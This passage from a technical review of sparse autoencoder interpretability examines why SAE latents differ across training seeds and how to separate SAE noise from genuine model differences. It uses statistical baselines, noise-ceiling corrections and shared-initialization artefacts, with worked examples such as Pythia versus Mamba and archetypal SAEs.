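Here $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of directions, divided by the sum of all the singular values. When equal numbers of latents were compared, the effective rank was 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for stable ones. Unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller region, but it still has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions.

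The unstable latents occupied a similar region across seeds. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents described another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. This is weaker evidence when the subspace is large, since 500 of 768 dimensions would capture about 65% of the squared length of a random vector. A simple classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone also supports the finding. It did about as well on an SAE with another seed as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 0.67 and 0.73.

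Gerasimov and colleagues then measured how much unstable latents matter to the reconstruction. They compared zeroing the activations of randomly chosen stable latents with zeroing those of four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Removing the unstable latents still reduced explained variance much less. It also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions less when the altered reconstruction replaced the original activations.

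Unstable latents also tend to represent parts of words more often than stable ones do, and phrases less often. Among latents with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent fired on words starting with "Tro", and one stable latent fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. In a cross-model comparison, the absence of a latent for a fragment of spelling from one model's SAE is therefore especially weak evidence that the models differ.

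These results fit the idea that SAEs learn different axes in a shared region, but they don't show that one SAE's unstable latents are recombinations of another's. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that this mechanism produces every unstable latent.

### Concepts that follow a curve

Some concepts may not correspond to separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies *manifolds*, smooth curves or surfaces along which a concept varies. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, activations for the days of the week form a loop. Moving activations along such a path changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

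An SAE can represent a curve in several ways. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the curve, and how strongly each one fires varies along the curve. In *shattering*, each latent covers a separate stretch of the curve. In *dilution*, many overlapping latents fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic mixtures of known shapes and found that increasing $k$ moved the SAEs from shattering to capture and then to dilution.

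The five types of SAE trained on Llama mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a concept took many more latents than the number of dimensions its curve occupied. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, firing once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can explain differences between seeds, because there are many equally valid ways to divide up a curve. Suppose one SAE divides temperature into ten-degree ranges starting at 0, 10 and 20, and another uses ranges starting at 5, 15 and 25. Each latent then shares half its range with each of two latents in the other SAE and has no exact counterpart. Their main experiments vary the type, size and sparsity of the SAE, not the seed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

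Decoder cosine is a poor way to detect such groups. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and tried to recover the groups from pairwise similarities. Decoder cosine and activation correlation both failed, because latents that cover different stretches of one curve can point in different directions and never fire on the same token. Measures of which latents often or rarely fire together separated the groups much better.

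### Is there a true set of features to find?

Paulo and Belrose conclude from the disagreement between seeds that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of what the model truly uses. Nelson and colleagues are less willing to accept this, arguing that mechanistic interpretability assumes a model has a true mechanism, so two SAEs that find different mechanisms can't both be correct. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on every feature is hard to achieve, but argue that a stable decomposition is far more useful scientifically. They point to a PW-MCC of about 0.80 as evidence of how much stability good design can provide.

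Whether two SAE dictionaries conflict depends partly on how they are interpreted. Both can be valid descriptions of the same activations, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest, just as a map with north–south axes and one with diagonal axes can both locate every point. They conflict only if each is presented as the list of units the model computes with. Many uses of SAEs depend on that stronger interpretation, for instance when researchers trace a model's behaviour to particular latents.

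The experiments support neither view completely. On Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, better SAEs recovered the true features, so some disagreement is a fault of the method. But on real activations, where nobody knows the true features, the design with the best reconstruction agreed least across seeds. Yet about half of the latents in a GPT-2 TopK SAE reappear in at least 95% of other runs, which would be very surprising if the choice of dictionary were arbitrary. Most likely, the activations and the SAE's training objective together largely determine part of the dictionary but not the rest. Even for the reproducible part, Song and colleagues warn that consistency does not prove an explanation is faithful to the model.

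### What an unmatched latent may mean

A latent with no counterpart in a second dictionary may represent something the second SAE failed to learn, or the second SAE may spread the same content over several latents that each resemble it only slightly. A low best-match cosine is compatible with both. To distinguish them, we can test whether the second SAE reconstructs that content, with its usual few active latents, on the tokens where the first SAE's latent fires. Showing that some combination of the second dictionary's directions could produce the latent's direction isn't enough, because 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can normally be combined to produce any vector.

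Within one model, the stitching test used for dictionaries of different sizes can help show whether a second SAE captures the information in a latent it lacks. A latent can't simply be moved between models, so researchers comparing models can instead test whether a small group of latents in the second SAE predicts when the missing latent fires on new text, and how strongly. If it does, the second model also represents the information, even though no single latent matches.

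## How can the tool's variation be separated from the models'?

Each model needs its own SAE, so comparing two models changes the SAE as well as the model. Researchers can separate the two effects by changing one at a time. Wang and colleagues did this when they compared Pythia-160M with Mamba, and their comparison was an early template for such studies.

### Changing one thing at a time

Pythia-160M and the 130-million-parameter Mamba suit a comparison of architectures because they have the same tokenizer, training corpus and residual stream width. Wang and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents after every block of each model, which gave 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then matched each Pythia latent to the latent in any of the 24 Mamba SAEs whose activations correlated most with its own over one million tokens.

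They repeated the search with two closer relatives of the original. One was a second Pythia-160M trained with a different model seed, and the other was a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. The average best correlations were these:

| What differs from the original Pythia SAEs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE training only | 0.81 |
| SAE training and model seed | 0.76 |
| SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

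Perfect agreement would give a correlation of 1, so the Mamba result falls 0.26 short. Two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model already fall 0.19 short. Changing the model seed adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds 0.02. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba therefore appears without any change of model.

Other results suggest that the matches with Mamba are real. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the models when they ran the same search on individual neurons instead of SAE latents. The matched latents also tended to lie at the same relative depth, which would be unlikely if the matches were accidental. For example, a latent in Pythia's sixth layer usually had its best match near Mamba's twelfth.

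They repeated the experiment with RWKV, a recurrent language model, and found slightly lower similarity than with Mamba. They did not conclude that Mamba is more similar to a transformer than RWKV is, because differences in SAE training could explain the gap.

For each Pythia latent, Wang and colleagues then subtracted its best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba, and read the difference as the effect of architecture on that latent. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of latents and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. A change of architecture should rarely make a latent easier to find, so many of the positive values probably reflect chance differences between training runs. If chance can raise a latent's score by 0.14, it can presumably lower it by as much, so a moderate drop for a single latent is weak evidence about Mamba.

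### Why these differences are not variance components

It is tempting to say that SAE training "explains" 73% of the variation, the model seed 19% and the architecture 8%. But these percentages come from subtracting averages. A variance decomposition would start from a model such as

$$y_{ams} = \mu + A_a + M_{am} + S_{ams},$$

where $y$ is some measurement, $A_a$ is the effect of architecture $a$, $M_{am}$ is the effect of training run $m$ within that architecture, and $S_{ams}$ is the effect of SAE seed $s$ on that model. Estimating the variance at each level requires several examples of it. Wang and colleagues had one alternative set of SAEs, one alternative Pythia and one Mamba. With a third Pythia, the model-seed average might have been 0.74 or 0.78, and the architecture effect of 0.02 would have vanished or doubled.

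A Pythia latent also had about twice as many candidates in Mamba (about 590,000) as in the other Pythia (about 295,000). The best match from a larger pool tends to correlate more strongly, so 0.02 may be an underestimate. Starting from Mamba's latents gave higher correlations than starting from Pythia's, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to Mamba's larger share of simple, early-layer features. Between the two Pythias, the direction of the search made almost no difference.

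The averages also combine features that behave differently. Complex features tend to correlate less strongly than simple ones. With complexity rated by GPT-4o, this trend was weaker between SAE seeds on the same model than between models. This suggests that changing the model matters more for complex features than the overall average implies.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) comes closer to a variance decomposition, but of benchmark scores rather than matched features. It covers four variants of one SAE design, each trained with three seeds and scored at several points in training. For each of 34 scores, it compares the variance between variants with the variance between seeds and between snapshots of one run. For 15 of the scores, the choice of variant accounted for less than a tenth of the total variance. Even that share may be slightly overestimated, because an average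 over three seeds still contains a third of the seed variance.

A matching study could use the same approach, with several models per architecture and several SAEs per model. This takes much more compute than Wang and colleagues' design, but without it the 0.05 and 0.02 apply only to the models they trained or downloaded.

### What shuffled pairs can and cannot show

Many cross-model studies compare their results only with a chance level. Lan and colleagues obtain theirs by shuffling the matched pairs and recomputing two scores for the paired decoder directions. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the linear combinations of each set's coordinates that correlate most strongly across the paired latents, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the score mentioned earlier, measures whether latents close together in one dictionary are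 also close in the other.

Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 with the real pairs and 0.009 with shuffled ones, while RSA was 0.195 with the real pairs and about 0.0004 with shuffled ones. The paired latents are therefore arranged similarly in the two dictionaries, to a degree that would be very unlikely if the pairing were meaningless.

However, the score covers only the pairs that survive the filters, typically about 20%. In a comparison of two Llama models, only 7% remained. A high SVCCA score does not measure the similarity of the latents that Lan and colleagues filtered out, where most differences between the models would be.

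Shuffling also can't show whether 0.70 is high for SAEs. If two SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.72 with each other, the two Gemma models would be almost indistinguishable by this measure. If those two SAEs scored 0.95, the gap between 0.95 and 0.70 would be substantial and would still need explaining. The shuffled score would be near zero in both cases.

A smaller p-value does not mean greater similarity. Lan and colleagues compared groups of latents for particular topics in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. The 51 latents about nature had an SVCCA of 0.30 with a p-value of 0.01, while the 21 latents about countries had an SVCCA of 0.39 with a p-value of 0.07. With fewer latents, shuffled pairs score higher and vary more, so the same SVCCA gives a larger p-value.

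Lan and colleagues compare SAE seeds in an appendix. For two sets of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, SVCCA between the same layers averaged 0.376. For two ReLU SAEs on a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories, it was 0.94 after filtering. Neither number can serve as the baseline for the Gemma result. With 0.376 as the baseline, two different Gemma models would seem far more similar to each other than Pythia-70M is to itself, while with 0.94 they would seem very different.

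The Pythia-70M baseline doesn't fit Lan and colleagues' main Pythia comparison either. Its SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public SAEs in the main comparison. When Lan and colleagues used their own briefly trained SAEs, usually only about 2–4% of pairs passed the filters, which they attribute to the SAEs' lower quality.

### Baselines in newer cross-model studies

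The most useful recent example is a control experiment in *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares separate TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, trained on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models of roughly a billion parameters. Because these models use different tokenizers, it compares activations only at points where all four had read the same stretch of text. The median best correlation between latents of different models was 0.45, ranging from 0.40 to 0.51 across the six pairs, compared with 0.77 between two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds.

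Here the models matter much more than they did for Pythia and Mamba. SAEs on the same model fall 0.23 short of perfect correlation, and changing the model adds another 0.32, for a total shortfall of 0.55. In the earlier study, changing both the model seed and the architecture added only 0.07.

Several things could explain the contrast. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text, while the four newer models come from different companies with different training data. Wang and colleagues also searched every layer, whereas Ognev and colleagues compared one late layer of each model, so they would count a feature as missing if another model represented it at a different depth. Different tokenizers are probably a smaller factor, since 93% of the aligned stretches were a single token in every model.

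The baseline comes from a single pair of SAEs trained on one of the four models. If SAEs on Gemma 3 agree with each other less than SAEs on Qwen3 do, some of the 0.32 is due to the SAEs rather than the models.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses a reference point closer to the shuffled pairs. It studies diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several steps. It takes the 50 latents most strongly associated with sentiment or topic in each model and finds each one's nearest neighbour among the other model's 50. Its random baseline is the average of all 2,500 similarities, which is expected to be near zero. This baseline is too low for nearest neighbours, because the best match among 50 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of two of the models, has a cosine of about 0.08. A cosine between separately trained models may also be low simply because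 the models use different coordinates.

These are the reference points in the three studies that compare latents by correlation:

| Study | Cross-model result | Lower reference | Same-model result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.74 with Mamba, 0.76 with a second Pythia | Neurons: almost no similarity | 0.81, one alternative set of SAEs on Pythia |
| Ognev and colleagues | 0.45 (median) | Raw residual-stream coordinates: 0.14 | 0.77, one pair of SAEs on Qwen3 |
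| Lan and colleagues | SVCCA of 0.70 for one pair of Gemma layers | Shuffled pairs: 0.009 | SVCCA of 0.376 or 0.94, on other models with other SAEs |

Only the first two rows allow a direct comparison of cross-model and same-model results, and neither study measured the baseline for every model it used.

### One match rate, two meanings

Suppose 30% of the latents in an SAE trained on model A have a match in an SAE trained on model B. If two SAEs trained on model A with different seeds also match at 30%, changing the model has made no visible difference. If they match at 80%, the match rate fell by 50 points when the model changed, and SAE randomness can't plausibly explain most of the missing matches.

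The 30% baseline doesn't show that the models are the same, though. Suppose, as a simplification, that SAE training reliably finds some features and finds each of the others only once. With a same-model baseline of $b$ and a cross-model match rate of $c$, the experiment tests only the reproducible share $b$. The second model has a fraction $c/b$ of those features. The remaining $1-b$ would be missing from a second SAE whether or not the second model had them. The true share of features in both models could then be anywhere from $c$ to $c + (1-b)$:

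| Same-model baseline | Cross-model match rate | Reproducible features found in both models | Possible share of all features in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 100% | 30–100% |
| 80% | 30% | 37.5% | 30–50% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 80–100% |

With a 30% baseline, two models could produce the same result whether they share every feature or fewer than a third of them. A cross-model overlap equal to the baseline is much more informative when the baseline is high. Real latents don't divide so neatly into those that reappear and those that don't, but the bimodal reappearance rates in GPT-2 suggest that this simplification is closer to the truth than assuming that every latent is equally likely to reappear.

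A low baseline also makes the ratio $c/b$ less precise. Suppose the cross-model rate is 30% and the baseline is known only to within five points. With a baseline of 80%, the ratio is between 0.35 and 0.40. With a baseline of 30%, it is between 0.86 and 1.20. At the lower end of that second range, one in seven reproducible features would appear to be missing, and the upper end is impossible if only the model differs between the comparisons.

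Raising the baseline before comparing models can therefore be worthwhile. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a case where this was easy. In blocks 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B, a single direction accounted for 93–94% of the variance in activations. When that direction bypassed the SAE, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared across seeds rose from 14% to 68% in block 3 and from 8% to 92% in block 12. In the final block, where the largest direction accounted for only 11% of the variance, the share was already 96% and did not improve. Without the bypass, a comparison at block 12 could have shown almost nothing about how the models differ.

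Another option is to use the same SAE on both models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that SAEs fail badly when applied directly to a copy of the model trained with a different seed, even where the decoder directions look similar. A rotation fitted to one batch of activations restores most of the lost performance. After rotation, the SAEs explained 85–99% of the variance at every internal location tested in Pythia-70M. Because both models share an SAE, differences between SAE training runs can't affect the result.

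The experiment shows that one dictionary can describe the activations of both models. This doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that SAE dictionaries are universal up to rotation, because an SAE trained from scratch on the second model might still find a different dictionary, just as a second SAE on the first model would. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that each latent fires on the same tokens in both models.

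### Correcting for a noise ceiling

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century. If two tests measure the same ability but each gives somewhat different results on different days, the correlation between them will be below 1. The maximum they can reach is called the *noise ceiling*. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies this idea to language models, comparing how they arrange true and false statements across categories of fact. If repeated measurements correlate at $r_A$ for one model and $r_B$ for the other, the ceiling and the corrected agreement are

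$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}, \qquad r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}},$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the observed correlation between the models. With repeat correlations of 0.80 and 0.90, two models could not be expected to agree beyond 0.85, even if the underlying arrangement were identical.

Researchers who compare neural networks with people or brains use similar corrections. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) combines the reliability of human ratings with the agreement between ten separately trained copies of each network. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) derives one for brain recordings that vary from trial to trial.

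The formula requires a same-model baseline for both models, and Wang and colleagues report one only for Pythia. If Mamba's SAEs were equally reproducible, the corrected similarity between the models would be $0.74/0.81 = 0.91$. If two SAEs on Mamba correlated at only 0.70, the ceiling would fall to 0.75 and the corrected similarity would be 0.98; if they correlated at 0.90, the corrected similarity would be 0.87. So a second set of Mamba SAEs is needed to tell whether Mamba differs noticeably from Pythia or hardly at all. For the four newer models, the same calculation gives $0.45/0.77 = 0.58$ if all their SAEs are as reproducible as those on Qwen3.

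These corrected values are rough guides, because best-match correlations don't satisfy the formula's assumptions. Li and Ni (2026) list three in *Measured or Real?*: the noise averages to zero for every item, the errors in the two measurements are independent, and no run shifts every item at once. The formula also assumes that both measurements are of the same items. With SAEs, we first have to match each latent to a counterpart, and choosing the best of thousands of candidates favours pairs that happen to correlate well. If a latent has no counterpart, its best match measures a different feature, rather than the same feature with noise.

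Low reliability causes a more serious problem, because the correction divides by a number near zero. Li and Ni corrected the correlation between two measures of how hard an image is for a network to learn. They used two training seeds and treated each of the 100 classes in an image dataset separately. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the correction's mean squared error is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate seeds.

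They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. When they pooled all 50,000 images, this rule raised a correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. A cross-model SAE study could likewise report no corrected value when its baseline is close to chance. It should also print the uncorrected value next to any corrected one, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* recommends.

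In that study, two models measured with the same seed received the same sample of sentences, which raised their apparent agreement by 0.035 in one comparison. Its main results therefore compare models across different seeds. SAEs that start from the same weights can inflate agreement in a similar way, but by more.

Reliability can also strengthen a claim that two models differ. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines which questions language models answer differently when irrelevant text is added to the prompt, and finds almost no correlation between models. Noise could have hidden a real correlation, but each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable, with a corrected reliability of at least 0.75 on one benchmark, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Similarly, to show that two models have different features, researchers need to show that their SAEs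 would find a shared feature if there were one.

### Testing one latent at a time

Reappearance rates make it possible to apply this argument to individual latents. Suppose latent $i$ in an SAE on model A reappears in a share $p_i$ of other SAEs on model A, and we find no match for it in $m$ SAEs trained on model B. If model B represented the feature in the same way, the probability of this happening by chance would be

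$$P(\text{no match in any of } m \text{ dictionaries}) = (1-p_i)^m.$$

| Reappearance rate in model A | One dictionary | Three dictionaries | Five dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.343 | 0.168 |

A latent with a rate of 0.95 would be missing from all three dictionaries only once in 8,000 cases, so its absence is strong evidence that the models differ. With a rate of 0.30, it would be missing about a third of the time, and it would take nine dictionaries to bring that probability below 5%.

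The calculation assumes that the SAE seeds are independent, as Gerasimov and colleagues do when they treat the number of reappearances as binomial. It also assumes that SAEs trained on model B would find the feature as reliably as SAEs trained on model A if both models represented it equally well. This second assumption can fail if model B's SAEs are less reproducible in general, or if model B represents the feature in another layer. The reappearance rates must be computed with the same matching rule as the cross-model comparison.

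The reappearance rate is also uncertain. If a latent reappears in all eight of the other SAEs in a set of nine, its true rate could still be as low as 0.69 at 95% confidence. The chance that three dictionaries all miss it would then be 3% rather than near zero. If a latent reappears in all of 95 others, as some in the GPT-2 experiment may have, the lower limit is 0.97.

Testing thousands of latents produces false alarms even at a very low error rate. About 8,500 latents in the GPT-2 TopK SAE were stable. If each had exactly a 0.95 chance of appearing in any given dictionary, about one would be missing from all three dictionaries by chance. A fourth dictionary would reduce the expected number to about 0.05.

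A latent that passes this test is a good candidate for a real difference between the models. However, the second model may represent the feature with several latents, so the small-group test described earlier is still necessary.

### Thirty-six pairs from nine runs

The nine SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's experiment on Pythia-160M form 36 pairs but come from only nine independent runs. Each SAE belongs to eight pairs, so one unusual run affects eight of the 36 match rates.

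*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares SAEs trained with different seeds, each with only 15 latents, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Five seeds gave ten pairs, with match rates from 80% to 100% and an average of 93.3%. All seven pairs below 100% involved seed 1 or seed 2, while the other three seeds matched one another completely. Treating the ten rates as independent would hide that two runs account for all the disagreement.

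To see how much this matters, suppose the match rate between SAEs $i$ and $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ describes how typical run $i$ is and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. With $n$ runs, the variance of the average match rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar m) = \frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}.$$

If differences between runs dominate, treating the pairs as independent gives a variance that is too small by a factor of $n-1$. For nine runs, the standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats statistics from seed pairs as dependent for this reason. A simple remedy is to leave out one whole SAE at a time and see how much the average changes.

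The same caution applies to tests of whether two models differ. With three SAEs on each model, there are six same-model pairs and nine cross-model pairs. We could test whether the same-model pairs agree more than the within-group pairs do when we divide the six SAEs at random into two groups of three. But there are only ten such divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, however different the models are. Four SAEs per model give 35 divisions and a minimum p-value of about 0.03.

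A claim about an architecture needs several models of that architecture, each with its own SAEs. Three SAEs trained on one Mamba model can show that this model lacks a feature, but another Mamba model trained with a different seed might have it.

### When the model matters more than the SAE

*ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng), a benchmark of vision SAEs, appears at first to conflict with the evidence that SAE training causes much of the disagreement. It compares 60 SAEs trained on five vision transformers of the same size, using the same images but four kinds of pretraining. The choice of vision model explained over 90% of the variance on three of the seven metrics and over 60% on five. SAE settings mattered more than the choice of model only for reconstruction error. In the clearest case, SAEs on a model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images showed no spatial structure beyond chance,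 while SAEs on the other four models showed a lot.

But these metrics describe a whole dictionary, so their scores can be almost identical across seeds even if most latents in one dictionary have no match in the other. If the scores of individual latents had a standard deviation of 0.2 and varied independently, the average over 16,384 latents would typically change by only about 0.002 from one seed to the next.

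The shares of variance also depend on which models and SAEs a study includes. Gohil and colleagues chose vision models with very different training, so the model can account for a large share, and they compared the model's effect with that of SAE settings, not the SAE seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compares four closely related SAE designs, so random variation between seeds and snapshots makes up a larger share. Neither percentage applies to matching individual latents, where the seed affects the result directly.

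## When does the method itself produce the shared features?

SAE training can create agreement as well as disagreement. Two SAEs that start from identical random weights may end training with similar latents, even if their models have nothing in common. Two models can also appear to share features only because both were run on the same text. Neither kind of agreement shows that the models learned the same things. Shared starting weights account for much of one published result and probably explain two others.

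### How a shared start survives training

An SAE's decoder usually starts as a set of random directions. If two SAEs have the same shape and the same seed, each latent starts with exactly the same direction in both, so their match rate is 100% before training.

Training then turns the directions away from where they began. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the common starting direction of two such twins, and let $c$ and $c'$ be the cosines between $\mathbf{u}$ and their final directions. Those final directions are

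$$\mathbf{v} = c\,\mathbf{u} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \mathbf{v}' = c'\mathbf{u} + \sqrt{1-c'^2}\,\mathbf{w}',$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$ that represent what each latent learned. If the two latents learned unrelated things, $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ are nearly perpendicular in a space of hundreds of dimensions, and

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{v}') \approx c\,c'.$$

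If $c$ and $c'$ are both 0.84, each twin has turned about 33 degrees and the cosine between the twins is 0.7. Twins that both turn less than this will pass the usual threshold, whatever activations their SAEs were trained on.

Good benchmark scores don't prove that the directions moved further than that, because frozen and barely trained decoders also scored well in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

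How far a latent's direction moves from its initialization during training depends partly on how often the latent fires. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction error changes a latent's weights only on tokens where that latent is active, so rare latents get few updates and tend to stay near their initialization. When SAEs are trained from independent seeds, latents that fire often are usually more reproducible than rare ones. If rare latents match best instead, a shared initialization is a likely reason.

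The numbering of the latents provides a more direct test of whether two dictionaries shared a start. If they started independently, each latent has about a one in $F$ chance of matching the latent with the same number in the other dictionary, where $F$ is the number of latents in each. We should therefore expect about one such match in total, however large $F$ is. Hundreds would be almost conclusive evidence of a shared start. The test fails if someone reordered the latents after training, for example by how often they fire.

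A common seed has this effect only if it puts the same random numbers in the same positions of the SAEs' initial weights. The activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have different numbers of dimensions, so SAEs on these two models would start from different directions even with the same seed.

The effect of a shared SAE initialisation also depends on the matching measure. Between two separately initialised models, it inflates decoder cosine but should barely affect activation correlation. The same direction corresponds to different inputs in each model's coordinates, so two latents that never moved from their shared initialisation would fire on different tokens. Neighbouring layers of one model largely share coordinates, as do a model and a lightly modified copy, so a shared initialisation can inflate both measures in those comparisons.

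### Gemma Scope's common seed

*Mechanistic Permutability*, by Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), is the study of adjacent Gemma 2 layers that Paulo and Belrose questioned because all the Gemma Scope SAEs had the same seed. Its matching method needs no data, as Gerasimov and colleagues note. It compares the SAEs' weights, which is where traces of the starting weights would remain.

There is also good reason to expect genuine matches between adjacent layers, because a feature in the residual stream at layer 10 often keeps the same direction at layer 11. High similarity between the two SAEs could therefore come from persistent features, a shared initialization, or both. Paulo and Belrose base their doubts on the common seed, not on an experiment with new seeds.

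Comparing distant layers could help separate the explanations. Persistent features should become harder to match as the layers get further apart, because later layers overwrite or transform them. A shared initialization would leave some matches between latents with the same index, even at opposite ends of the model. Retraining a few of the SAEs with new seeds would be a cleaner test.

This concern doesn't apply to Lan and colleagues' study, which also used Gemma Scope, because it compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, whose SAEs can't share starting directions.

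### Archetypal SAEs

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a design that seemed to remove most of the disagreement between seeds. They used 2,000 latents on the vision model DINOv2 and compared seeds using the best one-to-one matching of latents. They report an average cosine similarity between matched latents of 0.93 for their design, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE.

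An archetypal SAE can't place its decoder directions freely. Before training, Fel and colleagues group the activations into clusters and store the cluster centres as the rows of a matrix $C$. With one latent per row, the dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The entries in each row of $W$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the centres. $\Lambda$ allows each latent to move a limited distance outside this hull. Fel and colleagues argue that tying the dictionary to the data in this way prevents training from reaching a different solution in each run.

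In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found a simpler explanation in the starting values. $W$ begins as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each latent starts exactly on one cluster centre. Because all the runs use the same centres, their decoders are identical before training. A new seed changes the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data.

Brzozowski and Chung initialized the decoder of an ordinary TopK SAE with the same cluster centres to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the initialization. The distances in the table are 1 minus the average cosine similarity under one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement between runs.

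| SAE type | Decoder start | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random, different in each run | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Shared cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK | Shared cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the shared start, the ordinary SAE agreed better across runs than the archetypal one on both models. The high agreement therefore did not require the archetypal constraint, which also made reconstruction worse. Brzozowski and Chung report identical numbers for an archetypal SAE with its constraint switched off, but this is only a check on the code, since removing the constraint turns the archetypal SAE into the TopK SAE in the last row.

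They also tested the constraint on Pythia-160M by giving two archetypal SAEs different random starts. The two SAEs converged, but more slowly than two ordinary TopK SAEs. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE fell from 0.88 to 0.35 for the archetypal pair, and to 0.17 for the TopK pair.

Brzozowski and Chung use *stability* for agreement between finished SAEs and *stabilisation* for convergence from different starting points. Only stabilisation shows that the activations, rather than the starting weights, determine the dictionary. In the same experiment, archetypal SAEs that shared a starting point stayed at a distance of zero throughout, so there was no convergence to observe. This result is hard to reconcile with the 0.170 in the table, although the two experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures.

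The shared start made less difference on Pythia than on DINOv2. The average cosine on Pythia was 0.80 with random starts and 0.89 with shared ones. The DINOv2 experiment used only pictures of rabbits, following Fel and colleagues' public demonstration, and Brzozowski and Chung did not vary the SAE settings. These experiments show that a shared start alone can produce high agreement, but not how much of the original 0.93 it produced.

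The cosine measure may have contributed as well. Activations often have a large average vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and every cluster centre contains it. If two centres are $\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{a}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ have equal length and are perpendicular to each other and to $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, their cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2}.$$

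This is above zero even though the centres have nothing in common except the average. Brzozowski and Chung measured a mean cosine between centres of 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and both fell to about zero once they subtracted $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation step that would have removed the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average in their own experiments, so the average can't explain the differences in the table.

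Archetypal SAEs could make two models look more different than they are, which is the opposite of the error a common seed can cause. Two SAEs trained on the same model would normally share cluster centres, while SAEs trained on different models would have different centres because the models' activations differ. The shared centres would raise the same-model baseline but not the cross-model rate. To avoid this, researchers would need to compute new centres for each SAE from a different sample of activations.

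### A pruned model that matches better than a second seed

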